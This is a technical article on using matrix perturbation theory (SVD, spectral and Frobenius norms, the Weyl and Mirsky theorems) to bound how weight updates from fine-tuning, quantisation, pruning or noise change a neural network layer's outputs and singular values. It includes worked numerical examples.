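# Bounding the effect of small weight changes on neural network outputs with matrix perturbation theory

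## Background: weight matrices, singular values and the size of an update

Matrix perturbation theory is the branch of linear algebra that describes how the properties of a matrix change when another, usually small, matrix is added to it. It has traditionally been used in scientific computing, where measurement and computer arithmetic introduce errors into the data. In *Stability and Accuracy*, Sun names three results such an analysis can yield: an expansion, which approximates the change in the answer; a condition number, which measures how sensitive the answer is; and a bound, which gives an upper limit on the change. Bounds are especially useful for neural networks because they hold for every update of a given size, including untried ones.

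A neural network stores most of its parameters in matrices. A typical layer takes a list x of n numbers, multiplies it by an m × n weight matrix W, and passes the m results y = Wx through a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. An update is any matrix E of the same shape as W, and applying it changes the weights to W + E. On the same input, the product then changes from Wx to Wx + Ex.

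Updates arise in several ways. In a training step with the simplest optimisers, E is the gradient of the loss times a small negative number. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new data, and E is the sum of many such steps, which equals the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters, restricts E to the product of two thin matrices, so that it acts along only a few directions. Quantisation rounds each weight to one of the few values that fit in, say, 8 or 4 bits, and E is the matrix of rounding errors. Pruning sets chosen weights to zero, so E contains the negatives of those weights and zeros everywhere else. On analogue chips, which store weights as physical quantities such as electrical conductance, noise adds an E that can differ from one reading to the next.

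The same theorems apply to all of these. The cases differ in how large E is and how its effect varies across inputs, and the singular value decomposition describes both precisely.

### The singular value decomposition

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple terms:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

The right singular vectors v₁, …, vᵣ and the left singular vectors u₁, …, uᵣ are sets of perpendicular unit vectors in the input space and the output space, respectively. They satisfy Wvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ, where the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ > 0 are the factors by which W stretches each vᵢ. This ordered list of singular values is the spectrum of W, and the number of nonzero ones, r, is its rank.

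W rotates the input so that the vᵢ line up with the coordinate axes, scales each axis by its singular value, and rotates the result so that the axes line up with the uᵢ. Either rotation may include a reflection. In two dimensions, W maps the unit circle to an ellipse, and the singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes.

The 2 × 2 matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has singular values σ₁ = √45 ≈ 6.71 and σ₂ = √5 ≈ 2.24. These are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25) and eigenvalues 45 and 5. The right singular vectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, and the left ones are (1, 3)/√10 and (−3, 1)/√10. W turns the plane 45° clockwise, stretches the horizontal axis 6.71 times and the vertical axis 2.24 times, and then turns the result 71.6° anticlockwise. For example, the input (1, 1) has length 1.41, and W sends it to (3, 9), which has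 length 9.49, or 6.71 times as much.

The eigenvalues of this W are 3 and 5, even though W can stretch an input by a factor of 6.71. This is one reason to work with singular values instead. Another is that most weight matrices are rectangular, and only square matrices have eigenvalues.

### Measuring the size of a matrix

The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is the largest singular value of W, σ₁. It is the largest factor by which W can stretch an input, so ‖Wx‖ ≤ ‖W‖₂‖x‖ for every x, where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of x. Camille Jordan found this value in 1874 by maximising uᵀWv over all unit vectors u and v (Stewart, 1993, *On the Early History of the Singular Value Decomposition*).

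The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is faster to compute because it needs no decomposition. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. In the example, the squared entries add up to 9 + 16 + 25 = 50, and the squared singular values add up to 45 + 5 = 50.

Writing both norms in terms of singular values shows at once how each bounds the other. The sum σ₁² + … + σᵣ² is at least its largest term and at most r times that term. Hence, for an update E of rank r,

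‖E‖₂ ≤ ‖E‖_F ≤ √r · ‖E‖₂

The Frobenius and spectral norms are equal exactly when the update has rank one. For a high-rank update they can differ greatly, and the magnitudes of the entries alone do not determine by how much. If E has rows (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1), both norms are 0.2. Flipping the sign of the last entry leaves the Frobenius norm at 0.2 but lowers the spectral norm to 0.141, because the two rows no longer point in the same direction.

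In layers of realistic size, the spectral norm of an update can be much smaller than its Frobenius norm. Suppose every entry of a 4096 × 4096 update is either ε or −ε. Its Frobenius norm is 4096ε whatever the signs. If all the signs are the same, the spectral norm is also 4096ε. If the signs are independent coin flips, then by random matrix theory the spectral norm is close to 2√4096 · ε = 128ε, which is 32 times smaller. In general, the Frobenius norm of an update this size determines its spectral norm only to within a factor of 64, the square root of the largest possible rank.

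Stable rank measures where a matrix falls in this range. It is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, and it lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. The update with matching signs has a stable rank of 1, and the one with random signs has a stable rank of about 1024. For W in the example, it is 50/45 ≈ 1.11, close to 1 because one direction dominates. Tiny singular values barely affect stable rank, unlike ordinary rank, so a LoRA update with a little rounding noise may have full rank but a stable rank of two or three.

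The relative size of an update is ‖E‖₂/‖W‖₂. Dividing by the norm of the original weights makes updates comparable across layers, because an update with spectral norm 0.2 may be negligible in one layer but severely damaging in another. For the example W, the update with four equal entries has relative size 0.2/6.71, or about 3%.

Relative update size compares E with the strongest direction of W, and inputs along weaker directions can suffer more. The condition number of W, its largest singular value divided by its smallest, says how much more. Provided W sends no nonzero input to zero, the output changes by at most the relative update size times the condition number, as a fraction of its original length. The example W has condition number 3. Adding the update with the flipped sign, whose relative size is 2.1%, moves the output for the strong input (1, 1) by 2.1% of its length and the output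 for the weak input (−1, 1) by 6.3%. (In numerical analysis "condition number" also has the wider meaning that Sun gives it, the sensitivity of any computed answer. The ratio of singular values is the version that belongs to solving linear equations.)

### Lipschitz constants, Jacobians and margins

A network also applies functions other than matrix products, and the Lipschitz constant measures how much these can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a function f, it is the smallest number K for which ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K‖u − v‖ for every pair of inputs u and v. For a linear layer, it is the spectral norm of the weight matrix. A bias vector doesn't change it, because the bias cancels in f(u) − f(v).

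ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, which means it never moves two numbers further apart. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, lists the constants of other common nonlinearities, with proofs and numerical checks. Tanh also has constant 1. The sigmoid has 1/4 and softmax 1/2, although earlier papers had given both as 1. Upper bounds computed with the older value are still valid, but looser than necessary. GELU, common in language models, has a constant of about 1.13, so a calculation that treats it as 1 no longer gives a guaranteed bound. Luo also cites a proof that standard dot-product self-attention, the core operation in transformer models, has no finite Lipschitz constant, so any bound on how much it stretches the distance between inputs has to assume a limit on their size.

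A Lipschitz constant bounds how much the output changes when the input changes and the weights stay fixed, whereas an update changes the weights for a fixed input. Lipschitz constants are still relevant to updates in a deep network, because updating an early layer changes the inputs to every later layer.

The Jacobian of a network at a given input is the matrix of first derivatives of the output with respect to some earlier quantity, such as the input or one layer's activations. Its spectral norm is the largest factor by which the network can stretch a very small change in that quantity, which makes it the local counterpart of the Lipschitz constant.

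The margin of a classifier on an input is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) considers a network whose final-layer weights are all multiplied by the same positive factor. If the final layer has no bias, this multiplies every margin by that factor without changing any prediction. A large margin is therefore meaningful only relative to the size of the weights, just as an update is small only relative to the matrix it modifies.

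### Three questions about an update

"How much did this update change the layer?" can mean three things, and the answers can differ wildly.

The size of an update E can mean how much it changes the output. For a given input x, the product of the weight matrix and x changes by Ex, whose length is at most ‖E‖₂‖x‖ and is zero if x lies in the null space of E.

The size of an update can mean how far it moves the weight matrix's singular values, which measure how much the layer stretches its inputs. By Weyl's theorem, no singular value moves by more than ‖E‖₂, the spectral norm of the update E.

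The effect of a weight change E can also mean how far the singular vectors turn, and so whether the layer still amplifies the same directions most. This depends as much on the singular gap, the distance between the singular values of interest and the rest of the spectrum, as on the size of E.

An update can change a weight matrix's outputs and singular values without changing its singular vectors. For example, adding E = 0.01W to W multiplies every output and every singular value by 1.01.

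If the update rotates all of the layer's outputs by 10°, every nonzero output moves by 17% of its length, but the singular values don't change. Comparing only the singular values of the two matrices would therefore not reveal the update.

In the last case, a small update turns the singular vectors by a large angle. Let W have rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 0.99), and let E have rows (−0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.01). Then W + E has rows (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1). Its singular values are still 1.01 and 0.99, and each output moves by at most about 1.4% of the length of its input, but the singular vectors turn by 45°. The update can turn them this far because the two singular values of W are so close together. Theorems about rotation therefore usually compare subspaces spanned by groups of singular vectors, and measure the rotation by principal angles, the angles between one subspace and the other.

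The quantity that matters depends on the task. Certifying a prediction requires showing that the final scores cannot move far enough to use up the margin, so it depends on the output shift through the whole network. Output shift also governs the choice of a training step, because no single step should change a layer's behaviour too much. A quantisation budget also concerns output shift, though engineers often measure it on calibration inputs, a sample of real data run through the model, rather than on the worst possible input. Compression that discards the smallest singular values depends on the spectrum. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base requires both the singular values and the singular vectors, because fine-tuning may strengthen a direction that the model already used or introduce a new one, and a change in the spectrum alone does not distinguish the two.

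### A short history

Eugenio Beltrami published the singular value decomposition in 1873 in a journal for Italian university students. Jordan discovered it independently and published it a year later. In 1907 Erhard Schmidt, working on integral equations, proved that keeping only the largest terms of the sum gives the best approximation of a given rank. This result turned what Stewart calls "a mathematical curiosity" into a practical tool.

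Perturbation theory for singular values dates from 1912, when Hermann Weyl bounded how much a perturbation can change them. Weyl wrote about symmetric integral kernels, the continuous analogue of symmetric matrices, and noted in a footnote that the proof also covered the unsymmetric case. Stewart's history gives a version for ordinary matrices that paraphrases what Weyl might have written.

Perturbation bounds for singular vectors came later than those for singular values. In 1970 Chandler Davis and William Kahan published a theorem on the rotation of eigenvectors for symmetric matrices and their complex counterparts. Wedin extended it in 1972 to rectangular matrices, which are the most common kind in neural networks, in *Perturbation Bounds in Connection with Singular Value Decomposition*. Gene Golub and Kahan had already proposed a numerical method for computing the decomposition in 1965,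 and applications followed. Stewart (1990), in *Perturbation Theory for the Singular Value Decomposition*, surveyed the theory for signal processing, where the matrix is a signal plus noise. The same year, Stewart and Ji-guang Sun published the textbook *Matrix Perturbation Theory*.

Spectral norms became prominent in deep learning theory in 2017. Bartlett and colleagues (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, bounded a classifier's error on new data by a quantity that grows with the product of the layers' spectral norms and shrinks with the margin. Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues used a perturbation argument to derive a related bound. The product of the spectral norms is also the simplest upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as arguably still the most popular such bound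 for large networks, though it can be far too pessimistic.

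## Bounding the output shift of a single layer

Adding an update E to a layer's weight matrix shifts the layer's output on an input x by Ex, whether or not the layer has a bias. This is exact if x stays the same, as it does when the update changes only this layer. *Revisiting Error Feedback for Model Quantization* (2026) relies on this when it traces a quantisation error through a network, so it needs an approximation only for the effect on later layers. Bounding the output shift of a single layer therefore means bounding the length of Ex. A nonlinearity with Lipschitz constant 1, such as ReLU, cannot lengthen the shift afterwards.

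### The worst-case shift

Let E have singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ and right singular vectors v₁, …, vᵣ, and let cᵢ = vᵢᵀx be the component of x along vᵢ. E sends each vᵢ to σᵢuᵢ, and the uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors, so

‖Ex‖² = σ₁²c₁² + σ₂²c₂² + … + σᵣ²cᵣ²

Replacing every σᵢ with σ₁ can only increase this sum, and the squared components add up to at most ‖x‖². Hence

‖Ex‖ ≤ ‖E‖₂‖x‖

The input x = v₁ has c₁ = 1 and no other nonzero components, so its output shifts by exactly σ₁ = ‖E‖₂, and so no smaller constant would bound the shift for every input.

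A plain gradient step on a single example changes the weights so that the example's input x lies in the worst direction. The gradient of the loss with respect to W is gxᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output, so a step with learning rate η changes the weights by E = −ηgxᵀ. This matrix has rank one and its top right singular vector is x/‖x‖ (up to sign), so it shifts the output on x by exactly ‖E‖₂‖x‖.

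### The average shift

For any vector, the squared length equals the trace of the vector's outer product with itself, so ‖Ex‖² = tr(Ex xᵀEᵀ). E is the same for every input, so averaging over inputs affects only the factor xxᵀ:

mean of ‖Ex‖² = tr(E C Eᵀ), where C = mean of xxᵀ

C is the n × n second-moment matrix of the inputs, whose entry in row i and column j is the average of xᵢxⱼ. *QERA* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2024) derives the same identity for quantisation error and rewrites it as a squared Frobenius norm, which in our notation is ‖EC^½‖_F². Here C^½ is the symmetric positive semidefinite matrix whose square is C. The average shift is therefore given by the Frobenius norm of the update after each direction is weighted by how large the inputs typically are in that direction.

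Sharma and Dobek (2026), in *QAM-W*, state the identity for a finite batch of inputs, so it needs no assumption about the input distribution. It uses the second moment C rather than the covariance Σ. If the inputs have mean μ, then C = Σ + μμᵀ, and the mean squared shift is tr(EΣEᵀ) + ‖Eμ‖². Using the covariance instead of C drops the second term. If every input is the same vector, for example, the covariance is zero, so the predicted shift is zero for any update.

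When the inputs have mean squared length 1 and spread evenly over all n directions, C is the identity divided by n. The root-mean-square (rms) shift is then ‖E‖_F/√n, so the Frobenius norm measures the average effect of E over such inputs.

A guarantee that covers every input, including adversarial ones, needs the worst-case bound, which requires only a limit on ‖x‖. For comparing two ways of compressing a layer, the average is the better measure, since the worst input may never occur. The average also gives a weak guarantee. If future inputs follow the distribution that produced C, then by Markov's inequality at most 1/k² of them can have a shift larger than k times the rms value. For example, at most 1% can exceed ten times the rms shift.

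### Two updates with the same Frobenius norm

A rank-one 4,096 × 4,096 update F·uvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors, has Frobenius norm F and spectral norm F. An update of the same dimensions with independent Gaussian entries of standard deviation F/4,096 also has a Frobenius norm very close to F, but its spectral norm is about F/32.

For unit inputs in uniformly random directions, the rms output shift is F/√4,096 = F/64 for both updates, even though their worst-case shifts differ by a factor of 32.

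The two updates differ in how much their shifts vary from input to input. The Gaussian update shifts nearly every random input by F/64, give or take about 1%. The rank-one update shifts an input x by F|vᵀx|, which is less than F/95 for half of the inputs. For about 5% of inputs it exceeds F/32, which is roughly the largest shift the Gaussian update can cause for any unit input.

Real inputs do not spread evenly over all directions, so the updates no longer produce the same rms shift. Suppose that 90% of the inputs' mean squared length lies along a single direction q and the remaining 10% is spread evenly over the other 4,095 directions. The table gives the rms shift for unit inputs, with the Gaussian update drawn independently of q.

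| Inputs | Rank-one update, v = q | Rank-one update, v perpendicular to q | Gaussian update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | F/64 | F/64 | F/64 |
| 90% along q | 0.95F | F/202 | about F/64 |

The Gaussian update has no preferred direction, so its effect hardly depends on how concentrated the inputs are. The rank-one update is now either 61 times worse than the Gaussian one or three times better, depending on the direction of v.

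Concentration this strong does occur inside language models. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the residual stream, the running vector that each transformer block reads from and adds to, in ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In middle layers, 70% to 99.9% of its variance lay along one direction. The cause is massive activations, which are very large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. In Llama-3.1-8B they occur mainly at the first position, and leaving that position out lowered the share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7% even without the first position.

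Other models show much less concentration. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), one or two directions account for 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with large activations there, while in models whose activations grow gradually, it takes hundreds of directions at every depth.

These figures cannot be applied directly to C for a particular weight matrix, because they describe variance around the mean and because these transformers normalise each token's vector before it reaches the weight matrices. Normalisation brings an exceptionally long vector down to roughly the length of the others, so a layer's inputs should be less concentrated than the residual stream. Computing C from those inputs is safer.

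There is also a theoretical reason to expect concentration at the start of a language model. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that word frequencies follow a power law and that the vectors for different tokens are nearly perpendicular. C is then a frequency-weighted sum of nearly perpendicular rank-one terms, and its kth largest eigenvalue falls off like the frequency of the kth most common token. An update that acts on the vectors of common tokens therefore has a much larger average effect than an update of equal size that acts on those of rare tokens.

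### Relative shift

A shift of 0.05 is negligible in an output of length 10 but serious in an output of length 0.1. The relative shift, ‖Ex‖/‖Wx‖, is the length of the change divided by the length of the original output.

Let W be the diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 0.1, and let the update E be 0.05 times the identity. The relative update size is 0.05/10 = 0.5%. The update changes the output for an input along the first axis by 0.5%. For a unit input along the second axis, the original output has length 0.1 and the update shifts it by 0.05, a change of 50%.

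W has condition number 100, so the earlier limit, relative update size times condition number, is 50%, and this input reaches it. For an invertible W, the largest relative shift is exactly ‖EW⁻¹‖₂, because substituting y = Wx turns the ratio ‖Ex‖/‖Wx‖ into ‖EW⁻¹y‖/‖y‖. This exact value can be much smaller than the limit, because E may barely act on the directions that W shrinks. If E were diag(0.05, 0), the limit would still be 50%, but EW⁻¹ would be diag(0.005, 0) and no output would change by more than 0.5%. When a layer has fewer outputs than inputs, W sends some nonzero inputs to zero, and the relative shift has no finite limit unless E also sends those inputs to zero.

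Real inputs do not always avoid the weak directions of W. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares the right singular vectors of transformer weight matrices with the main directions of the layers' activations. In one BERT matrix, the overlap was high for both the smallest and the largest singular values. A matrix whose singular values looked like those of random noise showed negligible overlap. Whether a layer's inputs lie along its weak directions therefore has to be measured.

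Averaging over inputs can hide this case. A common summary divides the rms shift by the rms output, √(tr(ECEᵀ)/tr(WCWᵀ)). In the diagonal example, suppose that half of the inputs are unit vectors along the first axis and half along the second. Every output shifts by 0.05, but the large outputs raise the rms output to about 7.1. The summary is then 0.7%, even though half of the outputs have changed by 50%.

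Whether the absolute or the relative shift matters depends on what the network does next. If a normalisation step rescales the output to a fixed length, the relative shift matters. If the network adds the output to a vector with a much larger norm, as transformers do, even a 50% change to a small output may be harmless.

### The spectral norm of random noise

For random updates, the size of the entries is enough to estimate the spectral norm. Let E be an m × n matrix whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s. Its expected spectral norm is at most

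s(√m + √n)

and for any t ≥ 0 the probability that ‖E‖₂ exceeds s(√m + √n + t) is at most exp(−t²/2).

*Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) gives a short proof. The spectral norm is the maximum of uᵀEv over all unit vectors u and v. Slepian's inequality, which compares the maxima of two families of Gaussian variables, shows that the expected norm is at most the expected maximum of s(gᵀu + hᵀv), where g and h hold m and n independent standard normal numbers. This maximum is s(‖g‖ + ‖h‖), reached when u points along g and v along h, and its mean is at most s(√m + √n). The tail bound then follows from Gaussian concentration, because moving the entries of E by a Euclidean distance d changes the spectral norm by at most d.

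For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, the formula gives 128s. With t = 5, the norm exceeds 133s with probability below four in a million, so a random matrix this large is very unlikely to have a norm much above the typical value.

Papers on neural networks sometimes use a looser tail bound. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) uses the fact that the norm of an h × h Gaussian perturbation exceeds t with probability at most 2h·exp(−t²/2hs²). At the same failure probability, this gives 420s for the 4,096-wide layer, about three times the tighter bound. The looser bound comes from the theory in *User-friendly tail bounds for sums of random matrices* (2010). The advantage of this theory is that it also covers sums of fixed matrices with random coefficients, and hence noise whose entries depend on one another.

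The formula's assumptions differ in importance. The Gaussian shape matters least. *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* (2010) gives the same √m + √n scaling, up to a constant factor, for entries whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, and a similar theorem for independent mean-zero entries with a finite fourth moment. (How well rounding errors fit this description is a question for the section on quantisation.)

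A nonzero mean matters much more, and it can dominate the update even when it is far too small to notice in any single entry. If every entry has mean 0.1s, the noise includes a constant rank-one matrix with spectral norm 0.1s × 4,096 ≈ 410s, over three times the norm of the random part.

The formula can also underestimate the norm when the variances are unequal. Suppose the entries in one row of the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix have standard deviation 10s instead of s. The average standard deviation barely changes, so the formula still gives about 130s. But the spectral norm is at least the length of any row, and the noisy row has length about 10s × √4,096 = 640s. Bandeira and van Handel (2014) allow for unequal variances in *Sharp nonasymptotic bounds on the norm of random matrices with independent entries*. They show that the expected norm of a symmetric n × n Gaussian matrix is at most slightly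 more than 2σ plus a constant times σ*√(log n). Here σ is the largest root-sum-square of the standard deviations in any row, and σ* is the largest standard deviation of any entry. With equal variances, the first term is 2s√n, as before. The second term matters when each row has only a few noisy entries. For example, if the noise matrix is diagonal, σ is s, but the norm grows like s√(2 log n). They also prove an analogous bound for rectangular matrices.

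### Computing the spectral norm

A full SVD gives ‖E‖₂ to within rounding error. Its running time grows as mn·min(m, n), which is practical for one layer but slow for every layer of a large model at every training step. The norm is much faster to compute for low-rank updates. If E = BA with inner dimension r, the QR factorisations B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂ reduce the problem to the r × r matrix R₁R₂ᵀ, which has the same nonzero singular values as E.

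Power iteration avoids decompositions. It starts from a random unit vector x, repeatedly replaces x with EᵀEx rescaled to length 1, and returns ‖Ex‖. Each step amplifies the component along v₁ more than the others.

Kireeva and Tropp (2024), in *Randomized matrix computations*, analyse the method for symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues, such as EᵀE. After t steps, the expected relative error in σ₁² is at most √(2n)·(σ₂/σ₁)²ᵗ. With n = 4,096 and σ₂/σ₁ = 0.9, this bound falls below 1% after 44 steps. For random noise, the top singular values almost coincide, so the useful bound is (1 + log √(2n) + log t)/t, which reaches 1% after about 1,270 steps. In practice, the error is often smaller than these bounds.

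Power iteration returns ‖Ex‖ for some unit vector x, which can never exceed ‖E‖₂. However many steps it runs, the estimate approaches the norm from below, so it cannot certify an upper bound. A steady estimate also does not prove that the method has converged. With E = diag(1, 0.9) and a starting vector proportional to (0.01, 1), the initial estimate is 0.9000, and ten steps later it is 0.9007. A program that stops when the estimate changes by less than 0.001 would return a value 10% too low. Random starting vectors make this failure rare, and *A Note On Estimating the Spectral Norm of A Matrix Efficiently* (2011) bounds the probability that the starting vector has too small a component along v₁. The resulting guarantee holds only with high probability.

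A certificate needs a method that never underestimates the spectral norm. The simplest is to use the Frobenius norm. Another upper bound is √(RK), where R is the largest sum of absolute entries in any row and K is the largest in any column. This bound is exact for diagonal matrices but loose for dense noise. For the 4,096 × 4,096 Gaussian matrix, it gives about 3,400s, while the Frobenius norm is 4,096s and the true spectral norm is about 128s.

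Repeated squaring is far tighter. The matrix G = EᵀE has largest eigenvalue ‖E‖₂², and the Frobenius norm of any matrix is at least its spectral norm. Hence ‖G‖_F^½, ‖G²‖_F^¼ and ‖G⁴‖_F^⅛ are all upper bounds on ‖E‖₂. For the Gaussian matrix they come to about 609s, 252s and 170s, and each costs one more matrix multiplication than the last. Combined with power iteration, they trap the true norm between two numbers. (A strict certificate also needs a small allowance for floating-point error.)

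Sometimes a program can multiply by a matrix E without access to its entries, as with the Jacobian of a network. *On Upper Bounds for the Matrix Spectral Norm* (Naumov, Rakhuba and colleagues, 2025) studies upper bounds for this case. The simplest draws a vector z of independent standard normal numbers and returns θ‖Ez‖, which is below the true norm with probability at most 0.80/θ. A 5% failure rate therefore requires θ = 16. Using the largest ‖Ez‖ from three draws lowers θ to 2.17. The paper's own estimator, Counterbalance, combines one draw with a short power iteration and requires θ = 1.76.

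In tests at the 5% level on matrices with spectral norm 1, Counterbalance had an average error of 1.01 on a matrix with stable rank 1.15 and 25.8 on the Jacobian of a convolutional layer with stable rank about 220. Three simple probes had errors of 2.04 and 36.8 on the same matrices. The errors grow with stable rank because the mean of ‖Ez‖² is ‖E‖_F², so the probes track the Frobenius norm. The stable ranks imply that the Frobenius norms of these two matrices exceed the spectral norm by only 0.07 and 14. When the entries of E are available, the Frobenius norm therefore gives a tighter bound that holds with certainty.

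### Signs of the wrong norm

Comparing a calculated bound with ‖Ex‖ on a few hundred calibration inputs exposes most mistakes.

The shift cannot exceed ‖E‖₂‖x‖, so a larger measured value indicates an error in the norm or the set-up. Either power iteration stopped too early, the update broke an assumption of the random-noise formula, or an earlier layer also changed, which changed x.

A shift far below the bound is harder to interpret, because it can occur either when the data avoid the worst direction or when the bound uses a needlessly large norm. Feeding the layer the input v₁ distinguishes the two cases. If the shift then reaches the bound, the norm is correct and the data avoid the worst direction. If the shift stays far below the bound, the bound is loose, most likely because someone used the Frobenius norm instead of the spectral norm. For the Gaussian update above, the shift at v₁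 is 32 times smaller than the Frobenius norm.

The opposite mistake is to predict the average shift from a weight norm, which makes the ratio between measured and predicted shift vary between layers. If the inputs were evenly spread, the measured rms shift would equal ‖E‖_F/√n times the rms input length in every layer. Sharma and Dobek compared the Frobenius error in quantised weights with the resulting output error and found amplification factors from 0.55 to 5.5 across layers and methods. Because this range is tenfold, the update with the smaller weight error can easily have the larger output error. Zhang and colleagues likewise show that reducing the weight error does not guarantee a smaller error in the model's output. If the trace formula gives too low a value on the same inputs that produced C, then C is probably the covariance matrix instead of the second moment, and the predicted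 mean squared shift should be too low by ‖Eμ‖².

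## Bounding the change in singular values

Two classical theorems limit how far an update can move a layer's singular values, using only the size of E. Let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … be the singular values of W and σ̃₁ ≥ σ̃₂ ≥ … those of W + E, with zeros included. Weyl's theorem limits each movement separately:

|σ̃ₖ − σₖ| ≤ ‖E‖₂ for every k

Leon Mirsky's theorem, from 1960, limits them jointly:

(σ̃₁ − σ₁)² + (σ̃₂ − σ₂)² + … ≤ ‖E‖_F²

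Neither theorem's bound can be tightened without more information about E. If W is n × n and E = c(u₁v₁ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ), every singular value rises by exactly c. The spectral norm of this update is c and its Frobenius norm is c√n, so both bounds hold with equality.

Mirsky's theorem is more informative than Weyl's for low-rank updates. A rank-one update of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has equal spectral and Frobenius norms, both denoted F here. Weyl's theorem alone would allow all 4,096 singular values to move by F. By Mirsky's theorem, at most 100 of them can move by F/10 or more.

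The eigenvalues of a square matrix have no comparable bound unless the matrix is symmetric or has some other special structure. For example, a 10 × 10 matrix with ones on the diagonal and just above it, and zeros elsewhere, has all its eigenvalues equal to 1. Adding 10⁻¹⁰ to the bottom-left entry moves each eigenvalue by 0.1, a billion times the size of the update.

### Proving Weyl's theorem

The proof rests on a description of σₖ that doesn't mention singular vectors. Choose any k-dimensional subspace S of the input space and find the unit vector in S that W stretches least. The min-max characterisation states that σₖ is the largest value this least stretch can take:

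σₖ = max over k-dimensional S of (min over unit x in S of ‖Wx‖)

The subspace spanned by v₁, …, vₖ achieves σₖ, because W stretches every unit vector in it by at least σₖ and stretches vₖ by exactly that much. No other S does better. The dimensions of S and the subspace spanned by vₖ, …, vₙ are k and n − k + 1, which add up to n + 1. Since the input space has only n dimensions, the two subspaces must share a nonzero vector. W stretches no unit vector in the second subspace by more than σₖ, so S contains a unit vector that W stretches by at most σₖ. According to *Eigenvalue Inequalities for Hermitian Matrices* (2021), this fact about intersecting subspaces also underlies several other standard eigenvalue inequalities.

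Weyl's theorem now takes three steps.

1. For any unit vector x, the triangle inequality gives ‖(W + E)x‖ ≥ ‖Wx‖ − ‖Ex‖ ≥ ‖Wx‖ − ‖E‖₂.
2. Let S be the span of v₁, …, vₖ. Every unit x in S has ‖Wx‖ ≥ σₖ, so W + E stretches it by at least σₖ − ‖E‖₂. As σ̃ₖ is the best value over all k-dimensional subspaces, σ̃ₖ ≥ σₖ − ‖E‖₂.
3. W is also W + E with the update −E added, and −E has the same norm. Repeating the argument with the two matrices exchanged gives σₖ ≥ σ̃ₖ − ‖E‖₂.

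Together, the last two inequalities are the theorem.

### The first-order formula

If σₖ is nonzero and differs from every other singular value, a small enough update moves it by approximately

σ̃ₖ − σₖ ≈ uₖᵀEvₖ

To derive this, we apply a fraction t of the update and write σ(t) = u(t)ᵀ(W + tE)v(t), where u(t) and v(t) are the singular vectors of W + tE. Differentiating at t = 0 gives uᵀEv plus two terms from the change in the singular vectors, σu′ᵀu and σv′ᵀv. Both of these terms are zero because u(t) and v(t) keep length 1, which makes their derivatives perpendicular to them.

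The formula explains why most updates move singular values much less than Weyl's theorem allows. The shift uₖᵀEvₖ reaches ‖E‖₂ only if E stretches vₖ as much as it stretches any unit vector and sends it along uₖ. In the coordinates given by the singular vectors of W, the entries of E are uᵢᵀEvⱼ. Only the diagonal entries, which are one in 4,096 for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, affect the singular values to first order. The off-diagonal entries mostly turn the singular vectors.

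If E is Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, independent of W, each uₖᵀEvₖ also has standard deviation s, whereas ‖E‖₂ is about 128s. A gradient step on one example, E = −ηgxᵀ, changes σₖ by about −η(uₖᵀg)(vₖᵀx). If the input x has no component along vₖ, or the output gradient g has none along uₖ, σₖ does not change to first order.

The formula can fail when the singular gap is small compared with the update. The background section gave a W with singular values 1.01 and 0.99 and an update that turned the singular vectors by 45°. The formula predicts that both values become 1.00, but neither changes. In a large random matrix, the singular values are so close together that the formula is unreliable for most of them. The overall effect of noise is still easy to calculate. Suppose W has independent Gaussian entries with standard deviation w, and E is independent Gaussian noise with standard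 deviation 0.1w. The entries of W + E are then Gaussian with standard deviation √1.01 · w ≈ 1.005w. The largest singular value therefore rises by about 0.5%, or 0.64w, whereas Weyl's theorem allows a rise of up to 12.8w.

### A worked example

Let W = diag(10, 1, 0.1), and let every entry of the 3 × 3 update E be 0.05. E has rank one, so its spectral and Frobenius norms are equal, and both are 0.15. The singular vectors of W are the coordinate axes, so the first-order change in the kth singular value, uₖᵀEvₖ, is the kth diagonal entry of E, which is 0.05 for every k.

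| | σ₁ | σ₂ | σ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Range allowed by Weyl | 9.85 to 10.15 | 0.85 to 1.15 | 0 to 0.25 |
| First-order estimate | 10.05 | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| Exact new value | 10.0505 | 1.0525 | 0.1470 |
| Relative change | 0.5% | 5.2% | 47% |

All three singular values change by about a third of the bound from Weyl's theorem. The squared changes add up to 0.0075, a third of the bound of 0.0225 from Mirsky's theorem.

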